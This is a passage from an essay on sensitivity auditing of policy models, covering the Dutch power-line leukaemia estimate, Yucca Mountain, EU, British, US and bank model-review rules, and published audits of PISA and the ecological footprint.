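De Jong and colleagues put five of the eight assumptions in the worst category, both influential and weak. They count the assumption about other factors as better founded, although it scores 1.5, the same as the causal link, which they put in the worst category. By score alone, six of the eight belong there.

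The assumption about average exposure shows why the scores were so low. The original epidemiologists mostly had data on who lived near a line, so an average was all that anyone could use. The harm might instead come from short peaks, rapid changes or exposure at night. If so, the zones and the relative risk would be different, and RIVM would have needed a different calculation. All six participants also rated the idea of a threshold as fictional or speculative.

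The second assumption in the table reveals a flaw in the scoring. Three of the six participants gave it 0 for plausibility. British and German studies had found that an outside source such as a power line explained only 25–30% of the homes with strong fields. But the assumption scored well on most other criteria, so its overall score was 3, well outside the danger zone. Participants also differed in how they understood its wording. An influential assumption that half the group finds fictional or speculative should get attention, whatever its median score. Anyone using this method should publish the separate scores, as de Jong and colleagues did.

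They conclude that the most troublesome assumptions all enter near the start of the chain. Saltelli and colleagues describe them as hidden in numbers that RIVM took from other disciplines, such as the relative risk. That is true of most of them, but not of the zone widths, which RIVM worked out with KEMA, an engineering firm. Because the assumptions enter so early, a sensitivity analysis of RIVM's own arithmetic would have been very reassuring. It would have shown that 10% more children per home raises the answer by 10%, but not that the answer is zero if magnetic fields don't cause leukaemia.

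Setting out the estimate in NUSAP's five parts shows the problem. The numeral is 0.4 to 0.5, the unit is extra cases a year in the Netherlands, and the spread seems to be a tenth of a case. The assessment could be de Jong and colleagues' own description, a very provisional estimate with low reliability. The pedigree is the table above. A reader who saw only the numeral, unit and spread would think that RIVM knew the answer to within about ten per cent.

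The review mainly changed what officials could honestly say about the numerical estimate of the risk. It didn't undermine Dutch policy, which was to avoid creating new situations where children spend long periods in strong fields near power lines. De Jong and colleagues thought it was strictly too early to put a number on the risk, but that the association still justified precaution. They also doubted more research would settle the matter soon, and they seem to have been right. According to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Power lines and health part I childhood cancer* (2018), there were indications, but no proof, that the fields cause leukaemia, so the policy should continue. It was still in place when the Council's *Power lines and health* (2022) appeared.

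### When people reject the model

An audit can also end with people refusing to use the model at all. The ExternE project calculated external costs, which fall on people other than a product's buyers and sellers. It included a figure for the external cost of a possible large nuclear accident, which was supposed to make the argument about nuclear power more objective.

Laes, Meskens and van der Sluijs (2011), in *On the contribution of external cost calculations to energy system governance*, broke this figure down into 30 calculation steps and assumptions. They used an internet survey of stakeholders to select the six most contentious, then ran a pedigree assessment on those six. According to Saltelli and colleagues, most of the stakeholders' objections came after the assumptions were made explicit. The stakeholders largely rejected the model as a policy tool because they found its assumptions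 implausible or contentious.

Calling an assumption implausible is a different complaint from calling it contentious. An implausible assumption probably makes the number wrong, while a contentious one may leave it fine for people who share a certain view and useless to everyone else. The survey also picked out the six most disputed points, and almost any model would look bad if people judged it on those alone. Many people also had firm opinions about nuclear power before they saw this model.

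The rejection still showed that a single cost figure can settle an argument only if both sides accept how the analysts arrived at it. Laes and colleagues conclude that the figure has limited validity as an indicator of sustainability. They also argue that ExternE could gain public trust from highly visible reviews like theirs. People can come to trust an organisation more because it let them reject one of its numbers. A company would find such a rejection harder to accept than a research project would, particularly if the number were its main argument for releasing a product.

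### Yucca Mountain and the limits of a range

A structural error is a mistake in how a model represents the world, rather than a wrong value for one of its inputs. The Yucca Mountain safety model may have contained an important one, because it treated the rock as uniform and used a single range for how water seeped through it.

Extending that range to include the 3 metres a year suggested by the chlorine isotope wouldn't have fixed the model. It would have represented water moving through the whole mountain at that rate, when more likely a little water had run quickly down cracks while most of the rock let very little through. To represent this, the modellers would have needed a different model, with fissures and faults in it. An analyst can include both models in a global sensitivity analysis by treating the choice between them as one more uncertain input, but somebody has to think of the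 second model first, which is the purpose of assumption hunting.

The comparison between 3 metres and 1 millimetre, the top of the assumed range, is also rough because the two figures measure different things. In the 2011 slides, Saltelli describes the assumed range as a flux, the volume of water that passes through each square metre each year. A flux of 1 millimetre a year is 1 litre per square metre. The isotope is evidence of how fast the quickest water travelled, and a small amount of water in a crack can travel fast even when the average flux is tiny. We therefore know the size of the error less precisely than the figure of 3,000 suggests.

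The chlorine evidence is not settled either. Saltelli wrote in the slides that it "could lead to" an upward revision of the range, and sixteen months later he and his colleagues wrote in the paper that it had "led to" one. If the isotope had reached the store in some other way, or if the measurements were wrong, the original range might have been reasonable, but the uniform rock would still have been an assumption that no run of the model could test.

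### Who takes part

In principle, almost anyone can join the extended peer community. Lo Piano and colleagues mention investigative journalists, whistleblowers, and members of the public who are affected by an issue or just interested in it. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that organisers find participants by identifying the institutions and groups involved in the issue.

The groups that have met were much narrower. The participants in the Dutch workshop on ozone and the growing season were specialists from research and government institutes. The power-line workshop had six participants: three from KEMA, which had helped to calculate the magnetic fields, an RIVM researcher who had worked on the original figure, a Health Council staff member, and van der Sluijs, one of the reviewers. Nobody represented the people who lived near the lines. Of these cases, only the nuclear study is known to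 have asked stakeholders which assumptions bothered them.

As a result, experts had to guess when they filled in the matrix's row on agreement among stakeholders. Participants in the ozone and growing-season workshop told Kloprogge and colleagues that they sometimes had no idea what to put, or that the answer depended on which stakeholders they imagined. In the power-line workshop, all six participants gave the middle score for each of the top three assumptions, as people might if they didn't know.

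Still, the insiders in the power-line workshop gave very low scores to assumptions that their own organisations' figure depended on. They may have been frank partly because they filled in their cards individually and because the lowest scores went to ideas from epidemiology, which wasn't their field. A panel of an AI developer's employees might be less frank about tests they had designed themselves.

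A lack of expertise and time also affects the results. The power-line group set aside one assumption, about leukaemia rates in different countries, because nobody present could judge it. An epidemiologist later explained that the assumption made no difference to the calculation. The group also ran out of time. The organisers asked participants to score the last three assumptions at home, but only four returned their cards.

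How a group discusses the scores also matters. In the trial by Kloprogge and colleagues, the ozone group discussed each criterion and then scored it straight away. The growing-season group scored without that discussion and its members disagreed more, though the group's larger size may explain part of the difference. Discussion lets people share what they know, but it can also push them towards an early consensus. Kloprogge and colleagues recommend a focused discussion followed by individual scoring, with a facilitator who keeps the discussion open.

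The main obstacle for people who didn't build the model is understanding it. Some experts in the growing-season group complained that they hadn't received enough information about the calculation, so a resident would presumably struggle more. Saltelli recommends preparing a simplified version of a complex model so that everyone can argue about it. This helps, but whoever simplifies the model decides what to leave out. A simple version of the Yucca Mountain model would very likely have kept the assumption that the rock was uniform.

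Another option, suggested by participants in a workshop on waste incinerators, is for stakeholders to choose an expert they trust to do the technical scoring. Residents could then object without first learning hydrology or epidemiology. But they would need money to pay the expert, and the model's owner would have to let the expert see how the model works.

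## What governments have required of policy models

An expert working for residents can examine a model only if its owner agrees or a rule requires the owner to open it up. None of the main government rules and guides on models in the European Union, Britain, the Netherlands or the United States requires a sensitivity audit. The European Commission offers the audit as an option. Elsewhere, governments require or recommend parts of it, such as an independent reviewer or a log of assumptions, under other names.

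### One sentence in the European Commission's toolbox

Before proposing a major law, the European Commission normally prepares an impact assessment, which compares the likely effects of several policy options and is published with the proposal. Officials write it using the "better regulation" toolbox. The toolbox's eighth chapter, *Methodologies for analysing impacts in impact assessments, evaluations, and fitness checks* (2025), includes Tool #65, a five-page guide to uncertainty. Near its end, the guide says that "the analysis can be extended to sensitivity auditing" if the framing needs a deeper look or stakeholders strongly disagree about the nature of the problem.

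The word "can" makes the audit optional for officials. Stakeholders probably disagree about the nature of most problems that reach Brussels, so the condition must often apply. But the department that drafts a proposal also decides whether its own framing needs an audit, and Tool #65 doesn't require it to explain a decision not to do one.

The Commission's description of the audit is also incomplete. It covers assumptions built into the model, subjective choices about framing and the need to anticipate criticism, and it warns against "quantification at all costs". It leaves out the first of the seven rules, about who owns the model and what they stand to gain. For more detail, officials have to look up the 2013 version of the *Latinorum* paper, which is in the reading list. The Commission doesn't say who should do the audit, whether the people affected should take part, or what to publish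 afterwards.

The Commission recommends even ordinary sensitivity analysis rather than requiring it. It warns that one-at-a-time tests can be "inaccurate or insufficient" but doesn't rule them out. In Tool #64, on discounting, it recommends recalculating the result with discount rates about one percentage point higher and lower, which is a one-at-a-time test if nothing else is varied.

The Commission's example of good practice comes from its 2012 assessment of biofuels. Growing fuel crops on existing farmland can push food production into forests, which releases carbon. Analysts used a model from the International Food Policy Research Institute to estimate these emissions for each crop, varied the uncertain inputs at random, and published the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile, which is far more informative than one number per crop. But the published chart covers only one trade policy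 scenario, whereas *Latinorum* would treat the scenario as another uncertain input.

The toolbox as a whole has become slightly more binding. In the 2015 edition, the European Commission told users to apply the tools "selectively and with common sense". It repeated this in 2023 but added that officials must apply some parts because they are linked to its better regulation guidelines. This changes little for a tool that is worded as an option, with "can". The guidelines, which the European Commission (2021) wrote for officials who prepare proposals or manage existing policies, are internal working rules, not legislation.

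SAPEA, a network of European academies that gives the European Commission scientific advice, discussed sensitivity auditing favourably in a 2019 report on science advice under uncertainty. The report may persuade officials, but it isn't binding.

### How the Commission checks its own work

Every EU impact assessment must include an annex on its analytical methods, as Di Benedetto, Basyte Ferrari and colleagues explain in *Modelling for EU Policy Support* (2023). This annex is the closest thing to a compulsory audit in the EU system. If officials used a model, they should name its developer there and say whether the model is public, private or open source. They should also set out its main assumptions and limitations, describe any peer review, and state whether outsiders can access the code, inputs and outputs.

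This annex is more useful to a critic than the option in Tool #65 because it is always included. It covers much of the fifth rule, on transparency, and a little of the first. But officials can satisfy it by disclosing that the code is closed, which leaves the critic unable to check the code.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews each impact assessment before the proposal moves on. According to Danciu, Martens and Marneffe in *Assessing the quality of European Impact Assessments*, the Board publishes an opinion that is positive, positive with reservations or negative. After a negative opinion, the department has to improve the assessment and resubmit it, which it can do at most twice. When they wrote, the Board had nine members: a chair and four others from the Commission, and four outside experts.

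Danciu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the Board rejected 39% of assessments at the first attempt and 7% at the second. In its annual reports, the Board comments on evidence, transparency, the choice and quantification of impacts, methods, and whether the EU needed to act. It doesn't publish its checklist, so an outsider would have to read its opinions one by one to find out how often it asks for a sensitivity analysis.

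The Commission can also skip the assessment. Kopp (2024) reports in *EU Impact Assessments and Deep Uncertainty* that 8.5% of the initiatives in its 2015 to 2018 work programmes had none, and that the Commission suspends its rules when it needs to act fast. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found the Commission's reasons for urgency insufficient for several proposals, including ones on migrant smuggling and farm policy, according to the environmental law charity ClientEarth (2026). But the Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy. Danciu and colleagues hope that courts might one day use a framework like theirs to judge whether the Commission broke its own procedures, but admit that the idea may be far-fetched.

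Impact assessments can also go out of date before a law passes. The European Parliament and the national governments usually amend a proposal after the Commission has published it. Saltelli, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues point out in *Impact assessment culture in the European Union. Time for something new?* (2023) that officials don't normally revise the impact assessment to match. Even a perfect audit of the assessment could therefore fail to cover the law as passed.

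### How often officials follow the advice

Danciu and colleagues randomly selected 100 impact assessments from 2016 to 2021 and found a sensitivity analysis in 51 of them, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The count is generous because they did not judge the quality of the analyses, and it may include some in which only one number was changed.

The same researchers judged that only 32 of the 100 used their main method of assessment properly. That figure is a rough guide at best, because elsewhere they say that 28% used their methods improperly, which leaves 40% in neither group.

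A comparison within the sample suggests that departments are more likely to carry out a step when it is compulsory. They have to hold an open public consultation, and did so for 93 of the 100 assessments. They did a sensitivity analysis, which the Commission only recommends, for 51. The comparison isn't quite fair, since any proposal can go out to consultation, while 17 of the assessments had no cost figures to vary. Excluding those 17 would raise the rate for sensitivity analysis to 61% at most, still far below 93%.

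The Board's approval is weak evidence of quality in this broader sense. Assessments that passed at the first attempt scored slightly worse on Danciu and colleagues' measure, with a correlation of −0.29. They conclude that the Board judges whether officials followed the Commission's guidelines, and that this differs from overall quality. Their own measure is also limited, because it mostly counts whether certain items are present.

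*Analysis of the use of models by the European Commission* (Petrov, Annoni and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 512 impact assessments from 2009 to 2014 and found that 81 of them, or 16%, relied on models. Some departments didn't make clear which model they had used, and the reviewers couldn't always identify the method or who had run the model. They counted 91 different models, 55 of which appeared only once, so a critic who spent months learning one might never see it again. The Commission's in-house scientists had no part in 42 of the 81 assessments.

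Models have become more common since then. Di Benedetto and colleagues found them in 40 of 118 assessments (34%) between January 2019 and May 2022. The Commission now keeps an inventory of the models it uses, which researchers at the European Parliament consult systematically when they appraise its assessments. The modelling centre behind the Commission's *Sensitivity analysis of models* also offers officials tools and services. A shortage of guidance probably isn't the main reason half of the assessments had no sensitivity analysis.

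Kopp thinks the guidance has a gap. Under Tool #65, officials start by giving each uncertain input a probability distribution, but for most policies nobody has the data to do this. He suggests that they instead compare options by regret, the difference between what an option delivers and what the best option would have delivered in the same circumstances. They would prefer the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

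In the bus example, the route makes £66,000 if everything goes well, so a council that turned it down would regret forgoing £66,000. If everything goes badly, the route loses £48,000, and a council that approved it would regret that loss. The rule favours running the buses, and nobody has to say how likely either outcome is. But the answer depends entirely on the two extremes. If the worst case were a loss of £70,000, the rule would favour turning the route down, so someone would still have to challenge where the extremes came from.

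### "Shall" and "should" in Britain

The British rules followed an expensive mistake. In 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to run trains on the West Coast main line, and the losing bidder, Virgin, went to court. While preparing their defence, officials found errors in the calculations behind the decision, and the government cancelled the award. The department's own procedures had missed the errors, and officials found them because a rival had the money and the legal right to challenge the decision.

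Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the most senior civil servant at the Treasury, reviewed the quality of government models. His review led to the first Aqua Book, a guide to checking analysis, in 2015. The current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025).

In the Aqua Book, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" means that analysts must comply or explain why they haven't. All analysis shall have some assurance, meaning checks that it is fit for its purpose. The analyst and the person who formally assures the work shall be different people, even on a quick job.

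The book's nearest equivalent to assumption hunting is the assumptions log, which should record each assumption's effect and reliability, who made it and why, and who signed it off. The entries for effect and reliability resemble the influence and pedigree scores from the Dutch workshops. Recording names is also useful because a critic who finds a weak assumption then knows whom to ask.

These requirements are weaker than they look, however. The UK Government's *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025), a management standard for all government analysis, sits above the Aqua Book. It requires each organisation to have a senior officer accountable for its analysis. But it only recommends, using the word "should", that analysts address uncertainty, that assurance include a challenge to the assumptions and scope, and that departments follow the detailed guidance in the Aqua Book. Departments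 are therefore only advised to follow the book's firm rule about independent assurance. Supporting tools, including those for assessing and communicating uncertainty, were explicitly optional under the first edition, according to the UK Government's *Aqua Book resources* (2015).

The assurer's independence is also limited, because the assurer must be separate from the analyst but answers to the official who commissioned the analysis, who may badly want a particular result. For complex and risky work, the Government Analysis Function suggests going as far as an external audit. The public has no formal role in challenging the analysis, although the standard encourages analysts to seek a wide range of views when they define the question.

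When a policy model goes wrong, the usual consequence is embarrassment and a review. After the Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25, it investigated internally and published an independent review. The reviewers praised the team for taking responsibility. The head of each department ultimately answers to Parliament for the department's use of public money, which includes having proper checks on analysis.

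Some departments take the work seriously without the threat of a penalty. The energy department trains staff by giving them a sabotaged model. The tax authority has a small team that reviews other people's analysis, including a sample of the models the organisation depends on most.

The Aqua Book also covers "black box" models, whose workings people can't see or easily understand. These include most AI systems and any model that a supplier keeps secret. A department that buys such analysis remains accountable for checking it. If the risk of a damaging error is high and extra checks can't reduce it, the department must consider abandoning the work. This puts pressure on suppliers, who may lose a customer if nobody can check their model, but only when the customer is free to leave.

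### American rights of reply and a Dutch checklist

American agencies have a stronger duty to answer outsiders. Under a 2000 law and 2002 guidelines from the White House budget office, anyone affected by information a federal agency publishes can ask the agency to correct it and appeal if the agency refuses. When the information is likely to influence important decisions, the agency must disclose enough about its data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the analysis. If it can't release the data because of privacy or trade secrets, it must test the robustness of its results especially carefully and document the tests.

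This nearly makes analysis both contestable and checkable, and companies have used it to fight regulations they dislike. But the duty applies to agencies, so it doesn't give the public a similar right to demand corrections from a company.

The Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 guidance on environmental models has more technical detail, including advice on sensitivity analysis, uncertainty and peer review, but it isn't binding. In a speech published by the White House (2012), an official described newer requirements to quantify the effects of regulations, using "state-of-the-art tools to deal with uncertainty". An agency can meet a requirement to quantify effects without asking whether it has framed the problem well.

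Of these official guides, the Dutch one is closest in content to a sensitivity audit. The Netherlands' environmental assessment agency produced it after the scandal over models at RIVM, to improve its own researchers' work, and van der Sluijs was a co-author. Its checklist starts with how researchers frame the problem and which stakeholders they involve, and only later covers the uncertainty in the numbers. But the guide gave outsiders no power to make a company or another ministry answer the same questions.

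### Banks and "effective challenge"

Most of these rules are for governments checking their own analysis. A bank's position is much closer to that of an AI developer making a safety claim, because the bank owns its models and profits from them, while its supervisors, and indirectly the public, are affected by the results.

American supervisors published their main guidance on model risk in 2011, and it shaped how banks managed models for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew several related documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

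The agencies kept the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need to know the subject, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank for colleagues to act on their findings. Sensitivity auditing has no equivalent of that last condition, so the council could ignore even a highly critical audit of the bus spreadsheet.

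The work overlaps a good deal with an audit. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and its developers' judgements. As part of testing, they may compare alternative assumptions. Validation, the formal check that a model is reliable enough for its purpose, generally comes before the bank first uses the model. If the bank can't wait, it should give more attention to the model's limitations and consider restricting how the model is used.

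The agencies also advise banks to look at the combined risk from models that share data, methods or assumptions. Before 2008, such a review might have caught the assumption about joint mortgage defaults, because so much else depended on it. An auditor who examines a single model can easily miss a mistake that every other model shares.

Banks can also compare predictions with events. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 6% do, the bank has strong evidence that something is wrong. A developer who claims that a catastrophe is very unlikely can't test the claim by waiting to see how often catastrophes happen. Reviewers would have to rely more on examining its assumptions and on indirect evidence, and the banking guidance is less help with those.

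Effective challenge is also only weakly binding. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". KPMG (2026) also reads the change to mean that departing from the guidance isn't enough on its own to attract criticism. To act against a bank for having no independent reviewers, a supervisor therefore has to link their absence to an unsafe or unsound practice or a violation of law.

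A flexible standard has advantages, because banks differ and a rigid rule can produce paperwork that satisfies an examiner without improving any model. The agencies want the effort to match the risk, so that a bank works harder on a model that drives its lending than on one that hardly matters. But a bank that wants to do very little can argue about what is appropriate for its circumstances, and the supervisor has to win that argument before changing anything.

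The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although the FDIC addressed its notice, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), to every institution it supervises. The agencies' definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so the council's bus spreadsheet wouldn't count as a model.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds that produce content or carry out tasks, though it still covers simpler forms of AI. The agencies call the excluded kinds "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to decide on suitable controls. For now, the most developed system for challenging a company's own models therefore does not cover the technology that AI developers sell. According to KPMG, the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI models, including generative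 and agentic AI. They may eventually extend the guidance.

The agencies also define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which leaves out most of the people a model can harm. Suppose a lending model wrongly turns down thousands of good applicants. The bank's reviewers would notice the lost business and perhaps the legal risk, but the applicants take no part in the review, though other laws may protect them. A regulator who adopted effective challenge for AI would need to widen the definition of risk to include harm to others. Otherwise, a developer could pass the review by showing only that its system was unlikely to harm the developer itself.

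Banks, too, often buy models from suppliers that won't disclose the code, data or method. The agencies still expect a bank to understand how such a model works, have someone validate it and monitor its results, but they don't force the supplier to disclose more. Like a British department, the bank has to decide whether it knows enough to rely on the product.

The table compares the regimes by what they ask for, who does the challenging, and what follows if somebody falls short.

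| Regime | Duty | Who challenges | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: sensitivity audit | Optional | Not specified | None |
| European Commission: impact assessment | Annex on methods compulsory; uncertainty analysis recommended | Regulatory Scrutiny Board | A negative opinion, after which the department must revise and resubmit |
| British government analysis | Independent assurance required by guidance; assumptions log on a "comply or explain" basis | An assurer separate from the analyst | Senior officials answer for failures, ultimately to Parliament |
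| US information-quality guidelines | Influential analysis must be open enough to reproduce, with extra tests if the data stay secret | Anyone affected | The agency must respond, and the person can appeal to it |
| US environmental model guidance | Sensitivity analysis and peer review recommended | Peer reviewers | None set by the guidance |
| Dutch environmental assessment agency | In-house guidance on framing, stakeholders and uncertainty | Mainly the agency's own researchers | No legal penalty |
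| US bank supervision | Effective challenge, as guidance | Objective experts with influence in the bank | Action only for unsafe practices or broken laws |

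## What published audits found, and what their critics say

None of these governments requires a sensitivity audit, so most published audits come from academics who picked a number they distrusted and examined it from outside. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) collects six of them, covering school rankings, nutrition policy, a plan for feeding the world, the ecological footprint and two kinds of water model.

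### School rankings, diets and farmland

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) is a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It began in 2000 and normally takes place every three years. The OECD ranks countries by their scores, and governments take the rankings seriously. In 2018, 79 countries took part.

Araujo, Saltelli and Schnepf audited PISA in 2017. As Lo Piano and colleagues recount in their 2023 chapter, the OECD reports only a standard error for each country's score, which mainly reflects chance in which pupils were sampled and doesn't cover the effect of leaving pupils out. The test's designers set a limit of 5% on the share of potential participants a country could exclude, but in past rounds some countries excluded more, including pupils with special educational needs and newly arrived immigrants. Weaker pupils are also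 more likely to miss the test.

If a country excludes 7% of its pupils, who would have averaged 400 points, and the rest average 500, the average for all pupils would be 493. The exclusions would therefore raise the reported average by seven points, which is more than the two or three points of standard error that the OECD typically reports.

The auditors wanted the OECD to vary all the doubtful choices together and publish a range for each country's rank, such as "between five and twenty". They couldn't calculate the ranges themselves because the data weren't available. Their audit therefore gives good reasons to distrust small differences in rank, but it doesn't show how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

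Lo Piano and Robinson (2020) audited a whole field, nutrition and public-health economics, by applying the seven rules to models that predict how policies on diet, smoking or exercise would affect disease. Many researchers use Markov models, which move imaginary people between states such as "healthy" and "diabetic" with set probabilities, even where a simpler model would do. Some understated the uncertainty in what people eat. Others filled gaps in one country's data with figures from another and didn't test whether this changed the results. Most sensitivity analyses varied one input at a time. One model of childhood obesity, used to compare policies across the EU, was privately owned and closed to outsiders.

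Lo Piano and Robinson conclude that analysts should sometimes decline to produce a number. They admit that this conflicts with official guidelines, which often require one. An official choosing between two anti-smoking policies may find that advice frustrating, but a made-up number would not help much either.

The food audit covered a 2016 article by Bahadur KC and colleagues, written as if by someone in 2050 looking back on how the world learned to feed itself. In this scenario, farmers had adopted better techniques, more adults were eating fewer calories, and governments had made unhealthy food more expensive and cut the American corn subsidy. As a result, the world needed 438 million fewer hectares of farmland.

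Saltelli and Lo Piano objected to the three digits. Estimates of the land farmed today are uncertain by about 20%, or some 1,000 million hectares, so nobody can forecast a change to the nearest million. (For 20% to equal 1,000 million hectares, the total must include pasture as well as cropland.)

The auditors are right about the digits, but their comparison makes the forecast look worse than it is. An error in today's total doesn't carry over in full to the estimated change. Bathroom scales that read five kilos too heavy can still show that someone has lost two. If the estimates of farmland today and in 2050 are both wrong by the same 20%, the saving is also wrong by 20%, putting the true figure between about 365 and 550 million hectares. The auditors' complaints about the assumptions are more serious. The plan assumes that yields will rise steadily for decades, with no allowance for exhausted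 soil or diminishing returns, and that people will accept the policies.

The most convincing result in the collection concerns models of how much water the world uses for irrigation. These models have dozens of inputs and need a great deal of computing power, but Puy and colleagues found in 2021 that a simple formula using only the area of irrigated land gives nearly the same answers. Under Rule 1, auditors should ask whether a model is bigger than the job requires, and Puy and colleagues tested this by building a smaller one. Most of the other findings are reasons to doubt a model's answer, without an estimate of how much that answer would change.

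### The ecological footprint dispute

The ecological footprint compares what people take from nature with what nature can renew. William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel developed it in the early 1990s, and the Global Footprint Network promotes it. Its best-known product is Earth Overshoot Day, the date by which humanity has supposedly used up what nature can renew that year.

To calculate the footprint, analysts add up the productive land and water that people need for crops, grazing, timber, fish and buildings. They then add the area of forest needed to absorb carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. To estimate that area, they take a year's emissions, subtract what the oceans absorb, and divide the rest by what an average hectare of forest absorbs in a year. They express everything in global hectares, which are hectares of world-average productivity.

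*Ecological Footprint Accounting* (Lin, Wackernagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that humanity uses 73% more than the Earth regenerates, the equivalent of 1.73 Earths. Carbon accounts for 1.04 of these (60%) and everything else for 0.69.

Giampietro and Saltelli (2014), in *Footprints to nowhere*, criticized almost every part of this. Their best argument is that the calculation is laborious but fragile, because the whole deficit depends on the carbon estimate. The current figures support them, since the footprint without carbon would be well under one Earth. Other critics had noticed the same thing. Scientific American's *Forget What You've Heard* explains that the world's cropland and pasture can't exceed the size of the planet, so at the global level only carbon can push the total above one Earth.

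If a hectare of forest absorbed twice as much carbon as the analysts assume, the footprint would fall from 1.73 Earths to 1.21. The overshoot would disappear only if the forest absorbed about 3.4 times as much as they assume. This test changes only one assumption, but it suggests that the size of the overshoot depends heavily on the forest figure, and that there would still be an overshoot even if that figure were quite far off.

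Goldfinger and colleagues (2014) replied for the Global Footprint Network the same year in *Footprint facts and fallacies*. They said that carbon is not solely to blame, because fossil fuels have reduced the need for land. Fertiliser raises crop yields, plastic replaces wood, and synthetic fibres replace cotton. Without fossil fuels, the other parts of the footprint would probably have grown. Elsewhere, they compare the footprint to a household budget, in which no particular purchase causes the overspending. Carbon's share of the footprint also ranges from 25% in low-income countries to 65% in high-income ones.

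This is a reasonable defence of adding the parts together. It doesn't help a newspaper reader who sees "1.7 Earths" and pictures vanishing fields and forests, when the number mostly reflects carbon dioxide building up in the air.

Much of the remaining argument was about what the footprint should measure. Giampietro and Saltelli wanted to compare human demand with what undisturbed ecosystems would supply. The footprint instead uses the actual productivity of today's land, including the effect of fertiliser, so a country that farms more intensively can appear to have more nature. Goldfinger and colleagues replied that nobody knows what an untouched planet would produce, and that cropland wouldn't exist on one. They also said the footprint was never meant to measure sustainability as a whole.

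In one of the more technical disputes, Giampietro and Saltelli claimed that the carbon calculation mixes up a yearly flow of carbon dioxide with a fixed stock of trees. Goldfinger and colleagues showed that it doesn't. The units are consistent, because tonnes per year divided by tonnes per hectare per year gives hectares.

The critics also said that a forest can't keep growing and absorbing carbon forever. The reply was that the accounts use the current absorption rate, and that the footprint will rise if that rate falls. This is consistent, but it means the headline result can change even if people consume the same amount. The analysts have since lowered their estimate of how much carbon forests absorb.

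Neither side proved its case on palm oil. Giampietro and Saltelli pointed out that a hectare of forest counts as 1.4 global hectares and a hectare of cropland as 2.2, so clearing rainforest for a plantation seems to increase nature's capacity by 57%. Goldfinger and colleagues answered that the accounts also adjust for local productivity. If the rainforest is 1.5 times as productive as an average forest, and the plantation only 0.8 times as productive as average cropland, capacity falls from 2.1 to 1.76 global hectares per hectare. But they argued only that such a fall was possible, and gave no measured figures for a real plantation.

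Giampietro and Saltelli's weakest charge was that Earth Overshoot Day is "in the end reassuring and complacent". They gave no evidence that the ecological footprint led anyone to do less for the environment. Goldfinger and colleagues asked in reply whether the Swiss feel reassured to learn that they use four times what their country can regenerate.

In 2016 critics and supporters of the ecological footprint published a joint paper, *Questioning the Ecological Footprint* (Galli, Giampietro and colleagues), in which they answered ten questions from both points of view. This was probably more useful to readers than another round of letters, but it did not settle the disagreement. Van den Bergh and Grazi, economists who had made similar criticisms for years, commented on the exchange in *Reply to the first systematic response by the Global Footprint Network*. They thought the criticism was accumulating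 and was coherent across disciplines.

The overshoot figure still has no error margin, and Lin and colleagues call the size of that margin an open question for research. They think the accounts probably understate the overshoot by leaving out things like soil erosion, and they point out that official statistics such as GDP also tend to appear without margins. But their own revisions raised the overshoot for 1999 from the 20% published in 2000 to 33% in the current accounts. This supports both their view that the early figure was too low and the critics' view that a single number without a range was too precise.

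Lin and colleagues also report that more than ten national governments have reviewed the accounts, and that the Swiss government reproduced its country's results to within 1–3%. Most models are checked less thoroughly. However, rerunning a calculation with the same method will give the same answer even if the method is wrong. The Swiss result shows that the arithmetic is correct, but Giampietro and Saltelli mostly questioned whether the method was appropriate.

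### What the record shows

People close to the method carried out most of these audits. At least five of the six in the 2022 collection rest on work by the collection's own authors, and Saltelli, who helped write the seven rules, took part in the audits of PISA, the food plan and the footprint. New methods often start this way, and the auditors don't hide it. But they chose their own targets and found serious faults in all six. Nobody can tell from this record whether the method separates good models from bad ones, because the record includes no model that passed after an auditor expected it to fail.

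Their access was also limited. Lo Piano and colleagues note that the food model was available only on request, as was the workbook needed to trace some of the footprint's conversion factors. Several of the irrigation models were open, but their code was poorly explained. Auditors can contest a good deal from published documents alone, which is encouraging for outsiders facing a secretive company, but checking claims is harder. The PISA auditors could say that the rankings were too precise, but they needed the OECD's data to say by how much.

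None of these audits provides evidence that it changed a decision. The OECD ran PISA again in 2018, despite the audit and an earlier public call for a moratorium, and Earth Overshoot Day continues. The Global Footprint Network credits critics with several improvements, including a better treatment of nuclear power, but it made that change in 2008, six years before Giampietro and Saltelli's critique. In the Dutch power-line study, only confidence in the number changed, not the policy.

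An audit might still have effects that nobody recorded. Officials may have quietly stopped quoting a number, or modellers may have been more careful the next time. It is also hard to know what the seven rules added, because critics had found many of the problems without them. Other researchers had criticised PISA's exclusions in 2007, ten years before the audit, and economists had been attacking the footprint since 1999. The audits usefully collected and organised these complaints.

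No published study appears to have tested whether two auditors agree. A simple test would give two teams the same model and documents, have them work separately, and compare their lists of the most important weak assumptions. The lists might well differ. In their 2023 chapter, Lo Piano and colleagues cite research in which different teams analysed the same data and reached different conclusions. They use it as a warning about modellers, but auditors make just as many choices.

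Before a government makes companies pay for sensitivity audits, it should find out whether the verdict depends on who does the auditing. Financial auditors also disagree, but they have detailed standards that an inspector can check they followed, whereas sensitivity auditors have only seven short rules.

### Objections to the method

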